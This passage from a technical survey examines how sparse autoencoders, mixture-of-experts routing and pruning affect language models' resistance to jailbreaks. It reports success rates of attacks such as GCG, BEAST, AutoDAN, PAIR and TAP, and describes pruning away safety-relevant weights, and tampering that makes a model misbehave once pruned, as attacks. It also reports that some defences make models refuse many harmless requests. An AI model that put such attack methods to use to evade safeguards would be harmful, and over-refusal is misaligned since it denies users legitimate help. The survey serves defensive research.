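Across six models, Saiyed and colleagues found that the autoencoder cut the median success rate of GCG from 55.0% to 19.05% and that of BEAST from 19.35% to 9.7%. In both comparisons, the attacker built the string against the version of the model that it then attacked. The table shows the percentage of about 218 harmful requests that got a harmful answer. "Sparse" means that the autoencoder is in place. The medians of the GCG columns are 53.2% and 20.0%, which differ slightly from the published medians.

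| Model | Dense, plain request | Dense, GCG | Sparse, plain request | Sparse, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 13.8 | 53.2 | 8.3 | 23.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 29.6 | 77.3 | 1.8 | 38.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 52.8 | 74.8 | 33.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama 8B | 18.8 | 49.5 | 26.1 | 14.2 |
| Llama 70B | 21.6 | 43.1 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 53.2 | 16.1 | 16.1 |

On average, GCG raised the harmful-answer rate by 28 points on the dense models and by 7 points on the sparse ones, so the autoencoder made the attack less effective. Under attack, the dense models' rate was 35 points higher than the sparse models', but 15 points of that gap were already there without an attack.

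On both Llama models, GCG did worse against the sparse version than a plain request did, so a sensible attacker would skip it. If the attacker uses whichever works best on each model (a plain request, a string built against the dense version or one built against the sparse version), the median still falls sharply, from 53.2% to 25.0%.

The BEAST result is much weaker evidence. On the dense models, plain requests had a median success rate of 25.6%, compared with 19.35% for BEAST. The string BEAST adds made harmful answers less likely, so halving BEAST's success rate shows little about resistance to a working attack.

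Saiyed and colleagues also ran GCG for 1,500 steps instead of 500 on 50 requests. With the extra steps, strings built against the dense models worked no better against the sparse ones, but the success rate of strings built against the sparse Llama 8B rose from 24% to 64% on the dense version. They don't report how well these strings worked on the sparse model itself, which would be the harder test of the defence.

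### Fewer features, earlier layers

The experiments that vary sparsity and layer use transferred attacks, which the attacker builds against the dense model and then tries on the sparse one. These attacks are easier to resist because the attacker has not adapted them to the autoencoder. The same attack strings succeed 77.3% of the time on the dense Gemma-2 9B.

| Active features (Gemma-2 9B, layer 20) | Transferred attacks that succeed (%) |
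|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9 |
| 36 | 3.2 |
| 68 | 14.4 |
| 138 | 15.6 |
| 310 | 21.2 |

Success rises steadily as more features stay active, but on Llama 8B it rose only from 0.5% with 32 active features to 2.3% with 256. The depth of the autoencoder's layer mattered more, as the next table shows for early, middle and late layers.

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.9% (layer 5) | 13.9% (layer 20) | 51.4% (layer 35) |
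| Llama 8B | 0.0% (layer 7) | 0.5% (layer 15) | 6.0% (layer 27) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% (layer 7) | 16.2% (layer 15) | 53.7% (layer 27) |

The earliest layer was not always best. In Qwen, 31.6% of transferred attacks succeeded with the autoencoder in layer 3.

The choice of autoencoder also matters. The main experiment and the layer experiment both used layer 19 of Llama 8B, but with autoencoders from different developers. Transferred attacks succeeded in 22.5% of cases with one and 0.5% with the other. This gap is larger than the range across sparsities in Gemma, so results from one autoencoder may not apply to another.

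### Resistance or damage

A sparse model may give few harmful answers because it resists attacks or because it is too damaged to write coherently. To tell which, researchers need to know how well it does ordinary tasks. Saiyed and colleagues did not measure accuracy on such tasks, so how much the models lose at each layer and sparsity is unknown. The trade-off they describe between defence and utility uses the harmful-answer rate on plain requests, which was 12.2% with the autoencoder in layer 5 of Gemma-2 9B and 23.9% with it in layer 27 of Llama 8B.

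Some of their other results are consistent with damage. They tried 1,500 existing jailbreak prompts and judged the answers in three ways. A detector that checks only for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the dense models' answers and 96.9% of the sparse models' answers as successful attacks, so the sparse models refused no more often. A classifier that judges content rated fewer of the sparse models' answers harmful, 16.0% compared with 23.2% for the dense models. A model that complies as often but answers less competently would produce this pattern. The evidence is only suggestive, because the margins of error overlap and a second classifier found a smaller drop, from 44.8% to 41.4%.

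A cheap check already exists. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) measures how much the loss in predicting the next token rises when the reconstruction replaces the original vector:

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}=\mathrm{CE}_{\hat x}-\mathrm{CE}_{x}.$$

It also reports the share of loss recovered, on a scale where replacing the vector with zeros scores 0 and keeping the original scores 1. This share can be high even when the damage is considerable. If the loss is 2.0 with the original vector, 2.3 with the reconstruction and 12 with zeros, the autoencoder recovers 97% of the loss, but perplexity rises by 35%. Reporting $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ next to each attack result would show whether the 11-feature model resists attacks or has simply lost most of its ability.

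Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, did measure ordinary performance, with a different defence. They compared the features active on the words of a harmful request with and without jailbreak wording around it, and selected those that shifted consistently. While the model runs, they push the selected features back by an average shift $\Delta$, then add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct:

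$$\tilde h=W_{\text{dec}}\big(z+\alpha\,m\odot\Delta\big)+b_{\text{dec}}+(h-\hat h)=h+\alpha\,W_{\text{dec}}(m\odot\Delta).$$

The mask $m$ marks the selected features and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The sparse code cancels out, leaving one fixed vector added to the dense activation. This defence uses sparse features to find a good direction but does not make the model's activations sparse.

It improved safety on four chat models against 12 kinds of jailbreak, including seven it had not learned from, and against an attack that adapts to the model's replies. Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, stayed almost unchanged in at least three of the models. The models' ability to follow precise instructions fell roughly in proportion to the gain in safety. A similar shift computed directly on dense activations did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons of ordinary performance. Sparse features can therefore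 help protect a model with a moderate, measured loss of performance, but these results don't show that the loss would be as small if everything were forced through a sparse bottleneck.

### Activations that change with the input

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found that harder inputs give sparser activations in a model's last layer, even without an added autoencoder. (This is a different Jin from the one behind TextFooler.) They measured a vector's concentration as the share of its squared length in its largest entries. For example, if a vector has one entry of 3 and nine entries of 1, the largest tenth of the entries holds 9/18, or 50%.

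The concentration rose with the difficulty of mathematics problems, the number of wrong options in a multiple-choice question, and the length of the context. It also rose when the context contradicted what the model had learned. The pattern held across several model families, though it was noisy for single examples. On 10,000 mathematics problems, the reported p-values were below $10^{-117}$. In a sample of that size, a correlation of about 0.23, which would explain only about 5% of the variation, is enough to produce such a value.

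This is a correlation. The experiments changed the inputs and observed the activations, but nobody made the activations sparser or denser to see whether accuracy changed. Difficulty may cause both the concentration and the errors, and other differences between the inputs may contribute. For instance, adding wrong options also makes the prompt longer.

Concentrated activations went with learning early in training, but with unfamiliar inputs later. When Jin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch, the top 5% of entries' share of the squared length rose from 27.5% to about 32% in the first 1,300 steps, while accuracy climbed from near 10% to above 60%. By step 5,000, the share had fallen back to 27.8% and accuracy was around 75%. This concentration also differs from the sparsity of an autoencoder's code, which is measured by counting active features in a middle layer, so the finding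 neither supports nor undermines the defence.

Small edits to a sentence can change which features are active as well as how many. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest autoencoder features before and after. Averaged over layers, about 11 of the 20 remained in the top 20 in GPT-2 and about 17 in Gemma 2 2B. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, about 5 remained in GPT-2 and about 14 in Gemma. The autoencoder is not the only source of these changes, since the language model's predicted next token also changed for 21% of the single-word edits.

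### How a tiny change can switch experts

A mixture of experts makes a similar selection among much larger units. In each such layer, a router gives every expert a score $z_i$ and keeps the $k$ highest, and the layer outputs

$$f(x)=\sum_{i\in S_k(x)}\frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_{j\in S_k(x)}e^{z_j(x)}}\,E_i(x),$$

where $S_k(x)$ is the set of selected experts. Each expert $E_i$ may respond smoothly to its input, but the set changes all at once when two scores cross.

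Sparse routing can make the output jump when the input barely changes. Suppose a token is described by one number $x$, and the router picks the higher-scoring of two experts, $E_1(x)=2x$ and $E_2(x)=-2x$. Their scores are $x$ and $1-x$, so they tie at $x=0.5$. At $x=0.501$ the router picks the first expert, and the output is 1.002. At $x=0.499$ it picks the second, and the output is −0.998. The input differs by 0.002, but the output differs by 2. The output gap stays near 2 however close the two points are to 0.5 on either side, so there is no finite Lipschitz constant across $x=0.5$.

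In *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) proved that an input drifting at random will almost surely reach such a boundary, and that the first one it reaches will be one where only two experts tie. They acknowledge that an attacker's changes may not behave like random drift.

Their remedy, SmoothSMoE, also admits experts that narrowly miss the cut. If an expert's score is less than $\epsilon$ below the lowest selected score $z_{[k]}$, the method computes

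$$u=\frac{z_i-z_{[k]}+\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

and multiplies the expert's weight by $u^a/(u^a+(1-u)^b)$ before rescaling all the weights to add up to 1. An expert at the edge of the margin gets a factor of 0, and one about to enter the selected set gets a factor of 1, so nothing jumps. The table applies this to the two-expert example with $\epsilon=0.1$ and $a=b=1$.

| $x$ | Output with ordinary routing | Output with smoothing |
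|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 0.499 | −0.998 | −0.011 |
| 0.501 | 1.002 | 0.011 |
| 0.55 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Smoothing removes the jump but leaves a steep slope. Between 0.45 and 0.55 the output still rises by 2, ten times as fast as the first expert's output alone. A classifier that uses only the output's sign would still change its answer between 0.499 and 0.501. Continuity limits the effect of extremely small input changes, but an attacker who replaces a whole word can usually change the input much more.

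### Better routers and swapped words

*Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* takes a different approach. In it, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2025) let similar tokens influence one another's routing. Their similarity-aware router replaces a token's own expert probabilities with a weighted average over the sequence:

$$\tilde r_e(u_i)=\sum_j S_{ij}\,r_e(u_j),\qquad S_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{u_i^{\top}u_j}{\tau}\right),$$

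where $u_i$ is the vector of token $i$, $r_e$ is the probability that the ordinary router gives expert $e$, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the average favours the most similar tokens.

Suppose a router assigns a token probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 for two experts, and assigns a similar token 0.30 and 0.70. Averaging the two tokens' probabilities with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives the first token 0.426 and 0.574. A small change that reverses the order of its original probabilities then no longer switches its expert, but an edit to the second token can now reroute the first. A related version takes the weights from the model's attention layer.

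Nguyen and colleagues mainly wanted to fix instability in training. With ordinary routing, up to 33% of tokens still changed experts between the last two passes through the data, and their methods lowered this share. Steadier routes between training passes don't guarantee that routes stay the same when somebody edits the text, so they tested the effect of edits separately.

Both teams trained language models on clean Wikipedia text and measured perplexity on the clean test text and on a version of it with swapped words. Their standard models each use two experts per token.

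| Router | Clean | Words swapped | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Tran Huu and colleagues) | 35.52 | 44.18 | 24.4% |
| SmoothSMoE, 2.5 experts on average | 34.35 | 42.85 | 24.7% |
| SmoothSMoE in training only, 2 experts | 34.62 | 43.18 | 24.7% |
| Standard (Nguyen and colleagues) | 34.84 | 43.59 | 25.1% |
| Similarity-aware | 32.03 | 39.92 | 24.6% |
| Attention-aware | 32.23 | 40.91 | 26.9% |

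SmoothSMoE has lower perplexity than the standard model on both original and altered text, but swapping words raises perplexity by about 25% in both models. Nearly all of its advantage on altered text therefore comes from better general quality. Similarity-aware routing lowers perplexity more, by about 8% on each text, but again hardly changes the percentage increase from swapped words. In the attention-aware version, that increase is slightly larger than in its baseline. Nguyen and colleagues also added similarity-aware routing to three other designs. The increase shrank from 27.2% to 25.2% in one and grew by less than half a percentage point in the other two.

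For the model in the third row of the table, Tran Huu and colleagues phased out the smoothing during training and used ordinary two-expert routing at the end. The finished model has the same abrupt boundaries as the standard one and uses no extra experts, yet it keeps about three-quarters of SmoothSMoE's improvement on both texts. Smoothing therefore seems to help mainly by making the model easier to train.

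Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of robustness here. If the model has to predict the swapped words, even an ideal model should assign them low probability, so some of the 25% is unavoidable. A classification test would avoid this problem, because the correct label stays the same when the words change.

### Whether switching experts does harm

Routers often switch experts when perturbed. In *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), perturbing film-review sentences changed the set of experts for more than half of the tokens in two language models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE. A token counts as changed even if only one of its experts differs. In *Variational Routing* (2026), small amounts of noise also changed the selection of experts in a 3-billion-weight model, most of all in the first two layers and some later ones.

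Wang and colleagues link this to failures of certification, which aims to prove that editing up to a given number of words cannot change an answer. The usual method for language models repeatedly hides random words and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. On film reviews, ordinary attacks broke more than 30% of the certificates issued this way. The team's method first certifies that routing stays within a larger pool of experts, then certifies a model restricted to that pool. It reduced the violations, in some cases to zero, but took about twice as long.

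They explain the failures by saying that routing turns the model into a different function for each input. But the guarantee behind majority voting holds for any fixed rule that maps texts to labels, including a model with abrupt routing, so switching experts alone cannot invalidate it. The failures could instead come from sampling too few versions of the text with words hidden, or from attacking single predictions when the guarantee covers only the vote.

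Experiments on images also suggest that switching experts can be fairly harmless. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022), attacks changed a significant share of the selected experts in every routed layer, yet the model stayed more accurate than a comparable dense model. Different experts must often have given similar outputs. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) compared attacks on the experts and the router of an image classifier and found the experts much more vulnerable. For text, researchers could attack a classifier, then rerun the altered sentence with each token forced through the experts chosen for the original sentence. If the classifier then answered correctly, switching experts had caused the error.

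Sparse routing may protect a model by reducing the noise that reaches the output. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) compares dense and sparse linear models of equal total size. Each input carries its signal in one block of features, but noise affects every block. The dense model adds up the noise from all the blocks, while a correct router passes on only the block that holds the signal.

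Suppose there are ten equally likely blocks with one feature each, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5. If the true weight on each feature is $\beta$, the best dense model shrinks its weights to $0.17\beta$ to limit the noise, and its average squared error is $0.83\beta^2$. The right expert uses a weight of $0.67\beta$ and has an error of $0.33\beta^2$. An input sent to a wrong expert has an error of $1.22\beta^2$, because that expert's feature contains only noise. If misrouting is unrelated to the noise, the sparse model has a larger average error than the dense model once more than 56% of inputs go to the wrong expert.

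The theoretical comparison assumes a nearly perfect router. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested real routers in four language models by sending the same token through other sets of experts of equal size. The routers chose well for tokens that the model predicted confidently. For the uncertain tokens on which hard reasoning depends, the routers' choices were uninformative and missed better routes. These errors occur on unaltered text, so an attacker may not need to push a token across a routing boundary to get a poor choice of experts.

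## Pruning chat models and their resistance to jailbreaks

Developers usually prune a chat model to make it cheaper to run, so any change in its resistance to jailbreaks is a side effect. Studies disagree about whether this ordinary pruning strengthens or weakens resistance, partly because researchers removed very different shares of the model. Other researchers prune to stop harmful answers, by looking for the weights that those answers depend on and removing them. This targeted pruning has produced larger gains in resistance, but it also makes models refuse more harmless requests.

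### Light pruning of the attention layers

In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used Wanda to prune the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2, without further training. They got the best results by pruning only the attention layers, at 10% to 30% sparsity. These layers hold about a third of Llama 2's weights, so pruning them to 20% sparsity removes only about 6% of the model.

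Hasan and colleagues wrote 225 harmful requests and put each one into ten jailbreak prompts, such as an instruction to play a character who ignores all rules. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model sorted the responses into refusals, failed attempts and full answers. They counted only refusals as resistance, so a model could not score well by being too damaged to answer.

At 20% sparsity, Llama 2 Chat's refusal rate was an average of 8.5% higher than the dense model's, but at 30% it was lower. Vicuna improved less, and Mistral hardly changed. Of the three, only Llama 2 Chat had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people prefer. Hasan and colleagues conclude that pruning helps most when a model already has good safety training, but three models are too few to establish this.

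The table gives further results for Llama 2 Chat. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and AdvBench is a public set of harmful requests, which the team put into the same ten jailbreak prompts.

| Attention sparsity | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | Perplexity | AdvBench prompts refused, of 5,720 | GCG successes, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.3 | 19.7 | 6.94 | 5,699 | 4 |
| 10% | 48.1 | 17.8 | 7.02 | 5,704 | 5 |
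| 20% | 47.5 | 18.2 | 7.16 | 5,706 | 4 |
| 30% | 47.0 | 15.5 | 7.26 | 5,695 | 0 |

Refusals on AdvBench also peak at 20% sparsity, but the dense model failed to refuse only 21 of the 5,720 prompts, so the differences involve only a few answers. The GCG result is also weak. The attack failed on all ten requests at 30% sparsity but succeeded on four again at 40%. Hasan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for the improvement at 30%, which was one of four comparisons. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives 0.087.

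Pruning to 20% sparsity lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.8 points on MMLU and 1.5 on GSM8K. However, none of the benchmarks measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, so the pruned model may have become more cautious in general.

To explain the gain, Hasan and colleagues measured how much of the attention from words in the harmful request goes to other words in the request, rather than to the jailbreak text around it. This share also peaked at 20% sparsity. Pruning may therefore reduce how much the role-play draws the model's attention away from the request, although a match across four sparsity levels is weak evidence. They also propose that Wanda limits overfitting, and tested this with linear regression. Pruning lowered the error on new data in 11 of 12 settings, but by at most about 2%.

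### Removing half the weights

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, pruned much more heavily, removing half the weights of three 13-billion-weight models in the 2:4 pattern with magnitude pruning, SparseGPT or Wanda. They compared the pruned models with quantized ones on MMLU and on eight measures of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and accuracy on adversarially altered sentences.

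In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, pruning significantly lowered trustworthiness, and its effects varied between models and measures. Quantization to 8 or 4 bits changed the models little. At 3 bits, models quantized with one method still did well on MMLU, but several of their trust scores fell, so a developer who checked only ordinary performance would have missed the damage. The project page recommends fully evaluating heavily compressed models before use.

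These results are compatible with those of Hasan and colleagues, who removed at most a tenth of each model in their main experiments. Resistance could rise with light pruning and fall with heavy pruning, as it did in many BERT experiments. Testing this would require pruning one model to many sparsities and running the same jailbreaks on each version.

More recent benchmarks measure the loss of accuracy well but provide less information about jailbreaks. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) pruned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to 50% sparsity in *UniComp*. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

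| Method | Llama, MMLU | Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 61.4 | 76.8 | 71.8 | 86.7 |
| SparseGPT, unstructured | 48.3 | 36.9 | 66.7 | 74.9 |
| Wanda, unstructured | 40.6 | 19.5 | 67.0 | 75.8 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 27.6 | 4.4 | 54.3 | 39.4 |

Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the Llama model with 2:4 sparsity has lost almost all the ability that the test measures. If such a model gave few harmful answers, that would be poor evidence of safety. Qwen lost far less ability under the same pruning, so a safe level of sparsity for one model may be too high for another. A 4-bit version of the Llama model kept its full MMLU score and scored 71.6% on GSM8K.

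Von Rad and colleagues also conclude that a pruned model can lose safety while keeping its performance. Their safety score averages three ratios of the pruned model's score to the dense model's: for resisting jailbreaks, refusing direct misuse, and not refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. This average can hide a large change. A pruned model that refused everything would be useless, but it would score 100, 100 and 0 on the three parts. If the dense model scored 60, 80 and 80, the pruned model's overall safety score would be 97%.

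*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) also covers SparseGPT and Wanda, but evaluates ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness instead of jailbreaks. *LLMCBench* (2024) combines robustness and truthfulness into a single score. Jailbreak success rates broken down by pruning method and sparsity are still hard to find for recent models.

### The claim that pruning makes jailbreaks easier

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, review the risks of running language models on local devices. They argue that pruning makes models significantly more susceptible to jailbreaks because it removes small weights that safety depends on, weakens the model's attention to earlier safety instructions, and makes the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests more similar. All three explanations are plausible, but the cited studies do not establish them for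 ordinary pruning.

For the last reason, they cite Hasan and colleagues, whose main finding was the opposite, and only the decline at 30% sparsity fits the argument. For the point about attention, they cite a study of compressing the key-value cache, which holds a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens. Compressing the cache discards or shrinks this temporary data but does not change the weights.

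The claim about small weights rests on a 2024 study by Boyi Wei and colleagues. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that study as finding that safety training depends on less than 3% of a model's weights. But the 2024 team deliberately found and removed those weights. Ordinary pruning would do the same damage only if it happened to remove them too. Researchers could check whether it does by counting how many of them Wanda or SparseGPT removes at each sparsity.

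In their own experiment, Huang and colleagues gave ten harmful prompts to six small models, at full precision and in 4-bit form, but did not compare any model before and after pruning. Two of the 4-bit versions refused one more prompt than the original, one refused one fewer, and three refused the same number. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that heavy pruning can damage safety along with other abilities, while light pruning has sometimes increased refusals.

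### Pruning as an attack

When a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can deliberately remove those related to safety. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tried to make this attack harder. During fine-tuning, they gradually removed the neurons on which safe behaviour depended most and trained the model to prefer safe answers without them, which forced other parts of the model to take over. Across four models from three vendors, the method made pruning attacks much less effective and lowered the success rate of some attacks by up to 90%. The models also became more truthful and largely kept their general abilities.

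*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) shows that an attacker can also tamper with a model so that it misbehaves only after somebody else prunes it.

### Scoring the weights behind harmful answers

A weight that helps a model write harmful answers may also help it write every other kind of answer. Targeted pruning therefore needs two scores for each weight, one for harmful answers and one for ordinary or safe ones.

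To find "unsafe tickets", Si and colleagues compare each weight's Wanda score on unsafe and safe answers. The answers come from the model itself, and a classifier sorts them. In the notation used earlier for Wanda, the score for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is

$$I_{ij}=\frac{|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j^{\text{unsafe}}\rVert_2}{|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j^{\text{safe}}\rVert_2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the size of the weight cancels out. An input with an overall activity of 6 in unsafe answers and 2 in safe ones then gives a score of 3 to every weight attached to it. The method therefore comes close to removing whole inputs. In the second matrix of a feed-forward block, where each input is a neuron, this would resemble structured pruning.

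The ratio also doesn't measure how much an input matters overall. Activities of 0.03 and 0.01 give the same score as activities of 3 and 1, although removing the input with the smaller activities would hardly change any answer. Si and colleagues partly make up for this by testing the pruned models as they go. Their best search keeps up to five partly pruned versions at each step, favouring those that make unsafe answers less likely while keeping safe answers likely.

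Orgad and colleagues use gradients instead. If $L$ is the loss on a harmful answer, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability, they score each weight by

$$I(W)=W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}.$$

Setting a weight to zero changes it by $-W$, so the loss changes by about $-I(W)$. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely. The weights with the most negative scores therefore support harmful answers most.

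They compute the same product on ordinary instructions and answers, but ignore its sign. If $S_{\text{harm}}(q)$ is the top fraction $q$ of weights on the harmful data, and $S_{\text{ordinary}}(p)$ is the top fraction $p$ on the ordinary data, they remove

$$S(p,q)=S_{\text{harm}}(q)\setminus S_{\text{ordinary}}(p).$$

This protects any weight on the ordinary list, however much it contributes to harm. A larger $p$ protects more of the model's ordinary ability but leaves fewer harmful weights to remove. Orgad and colleagues choose both fractions on separate validation data.

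### Targeted pruning compared with a safety prompt

Si and colleagues tested their pruned Mistral-7B against GCG and three other attacks. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts. PAIR and TAP use another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, and TAP explores several rewritings at once. For comparison, they used goal prioritization, which needs no training. It adds 775 tokens of instructions to each request, telling the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness.

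| Measure | Dense | Pruned | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success (%) | 53.2 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN success (%) | 45.7 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| PAIR success (%) | 54.0 | 21.8 | 8.33 |
| TAP success (%) | 51.2 | 13.5 | 4.33 |
| Harmless requests refused (%) | 22.7 | 46.0 | 59.7 |
| Usefulness (out of 10) | 8.07 | 7.13 | 7.33 |
| Processing time (milliseconds) | 35.0 | 34.9 | 81.4 |

Pruning greatly weakened all four attacks, but the safety prompt did better against three of them and left the model slightly more useful. However, the pruned model refuses fewer harmless requests than the prompted one, and pruning adds no delay. Pruning may also suit a developer who publishes the weights, since anyone running the model can delete a safety prompt. The harmless requests come from JailbreakBench and were chosen to be close in topic to the harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably meet fewer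 refusals than the table shows.

Pruning increased refusals of harmless requests less in larger models. On the 12-billion-weight Mistral-Nemo, it reduced unsafe answers to direct harmful requests from 24.2% to 4.33%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.7% to 25.3%. On the 23-billion-weight Mistral-Small, unsafe answers fell from 15.8% to 3.83%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 16.3% to 24.3%. Usefulness fell by 1.1 and 0.8 points respectively, about the same as the losses described above.

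Most of the change in Mistral-7B seems to be a greater tendency to refuse. On direct harmful requests, its refusal rate rose 37.5 points, from 55.7% to 93.2%, while unsafe answers fell by only 21.6 points. About 16 points of the new refusals therefore replaced safe answers. Si and colleagues also found that the pruned model predicted the text of harmful requests about as well as before. It still seemed to understand them, but it had become less likely to begin a harmful answer and more likely to begin a refusal.

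### A small set of weights shared across kinds of harm

Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning could remove a model's ability to write harmful answers, as well as its willingness. They used Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, and applied attacks that get around refusal. One attack, called prefilling, writes the first words of a compliant answer for the model. Another removes the weights responsible for refusal. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to answers that complied with the request and were specific.

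Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-weight model, sharply reduced these scores across the models and attacks. Removing the next weights in the ranking, or random weights of similar size, did not have the same effect. Si and colleagues removed about 3% of the weights, a share thousands of times as large.

Refusal cannot explain the whole reduction in harmful answers. Even when Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal, the pruned models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. Yet the models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

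The same weights also seem to contribute to many kinds of harmful output. Removing the weights identified from answers about malware made the models worse at producing hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the team had excluded requests that belonged to both the malware category and the one being tested. The weights identified from different kinds of harm overlapped substantially, but hardly any of them were also important for answering trivia questions.

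The pruned models largely kept their scores on knowledge, mathematics, code and reasoning. Instruction following declined most, partly because the models refused more questions, including harmless ones about financial advice. Pruning left much of the underlying knowledge in place. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the method offers little protection against an attacker who can retrain the model. Orgad and colleagues present it as a way to study models rather than a finished defence.

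This separation between harmful and ordinary abilities was clearer in models with safety training. In a series of OLMo 3 checkpoints, pruning could impair the harmful answers themselves, not just make the model refuse more often, only after the developers had trained it to prefer good answers over bad ones. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which lacked explicit safety training, Orgad and colleagues found no separation after disabling refusal.

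That result raises a doubt about the gains of Si and colleagues, who pruned a Mistral-7B-Instruct model and found that it refused much more often. If their method mostly strengthened refusal, an attack that bypasses refusal might bring back many of the harmful answers. Prefilling the pruned model's answers would test this.

### Refusal and accuracy on altered inputs

A model that refuses every request would resist every jailbreak but fail any test that requires it to classify altered sentences. Jailbreak resistance and accuracy under attack can therefore change in opposite directions.

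The benchmark that Hong and colleagues used counts a refusal as a wrong answer on altered sentences with known labels, but as a safe answer on the privacy tests, because the model has revealed nothing. A model that refused more often would score lower on the altered sentences and higher on privacy, even if its abilities had not changed. Hong and colleagues therefore marked results where the refusal rate had changed by more than 10%.

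Suppose a dense model labels 70 of 100 altered sentences correctly. After pruning, it refuses to label 20 of them, regardless of difficulty, and is as accurate as before on the other 80, so it gets 56 right. Its accuracy under attack is 56% if refusals count as errors, or 70% if the test leaves them out. The model has not become better at understanding altered text in either case, though the same tendency to refuse might considerably reduce the success rate of jailbreaks.

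As with the sparse autoencoders, a pruned model may also give fewer harmful answers because it is damaged. Ordinary users of a damaged model get bad answers to some questions that a cautious model could answer but would refuse.

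## How the choice of test changes the measured trade-off

Four papers report results for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT attacked with TextFooler on SST-2. Its clean accuracy was between 92.0% and 92.3% in all four, but its accuracy under attack ranged from 5.0% to 17.9%. The table shows these percentages and any that the same papers report for their other models.

| Paper | Dense | Dense, FreeLB | Robust ticket | EarlyRobust |
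|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 5.0 | 14.4 | 26.7 | – |
| Xi and colleagues | 17.9 | 29.4 | 28.6 | 28.8 |
| Li and colleagues, *Towards Robust Pruning* | 12.7 | 28.3 | 28.9 (30% sparse), 24.8 (50%) | 15.6 (50%) |
| Guo and colleagues, *RoSearch* | 12.4 | – | – | – |

The robust ticket scored 21.7 points higher than dense BERT in its original paper, but 10.7 points higher in the rerun by Xi and colleagues. The ticket's score hardly changed, so the gap shrank almost entirely because dense BERT scored higher in the rerun. Xi and colleagues may have carried over some figures from the original paper, since the ticket's average query counts under TextFooler (149.8) and TextBugger (53.9) are identical in both papers even though its accuracy differs.

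The next table shows the ticket's gain in points on all three datasets, over ordinary BERT and over a dense BERT trained with FreeLB. The *Towards Robust Pruning* figures are for the 30% sparse ticket.

| Data and baseline | Zheng and colleagues | Xi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, ordinary | 21.7 | 10.7 | 16.2 |
| SST-2, FreeLB | 12.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| AG News, ordinary | 13.6 | 6.6 | 14.3 |
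| AG News, FreeLB | 4.2 | 0.4 | −4.4 |
| IMDB, ordinary | 43.4 | 46.8 | 48.3 |
| IMDB, FreeLB | 28.4 | 23.6 | 19.5 |

On IMDB, the robust ticket has a large advantage over every baseline in every paper. On SST-2 and AG News, its advantage over FreeLB almost disappears outside the original study. Someone who read only the original paper would think that robust tickets beat adversarial training on all three datasets.

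### Why the baselines differ

The attack probably did not cause the gap between the first two papers. Zheng and colleagues and Xi and colleagues both ran TextFooler with a standard library's default settings on all 872 SST-2 test sentences. A weaker attack should raise every model's score, but InfoBERT scored 18.3% in both papers, while ordinary BERT's score rose by 12.9 points and FreeLB's by 15.0. These increases are too large to be due to chance, because a score's standard error on 872 sentences is at most 1.7 points.

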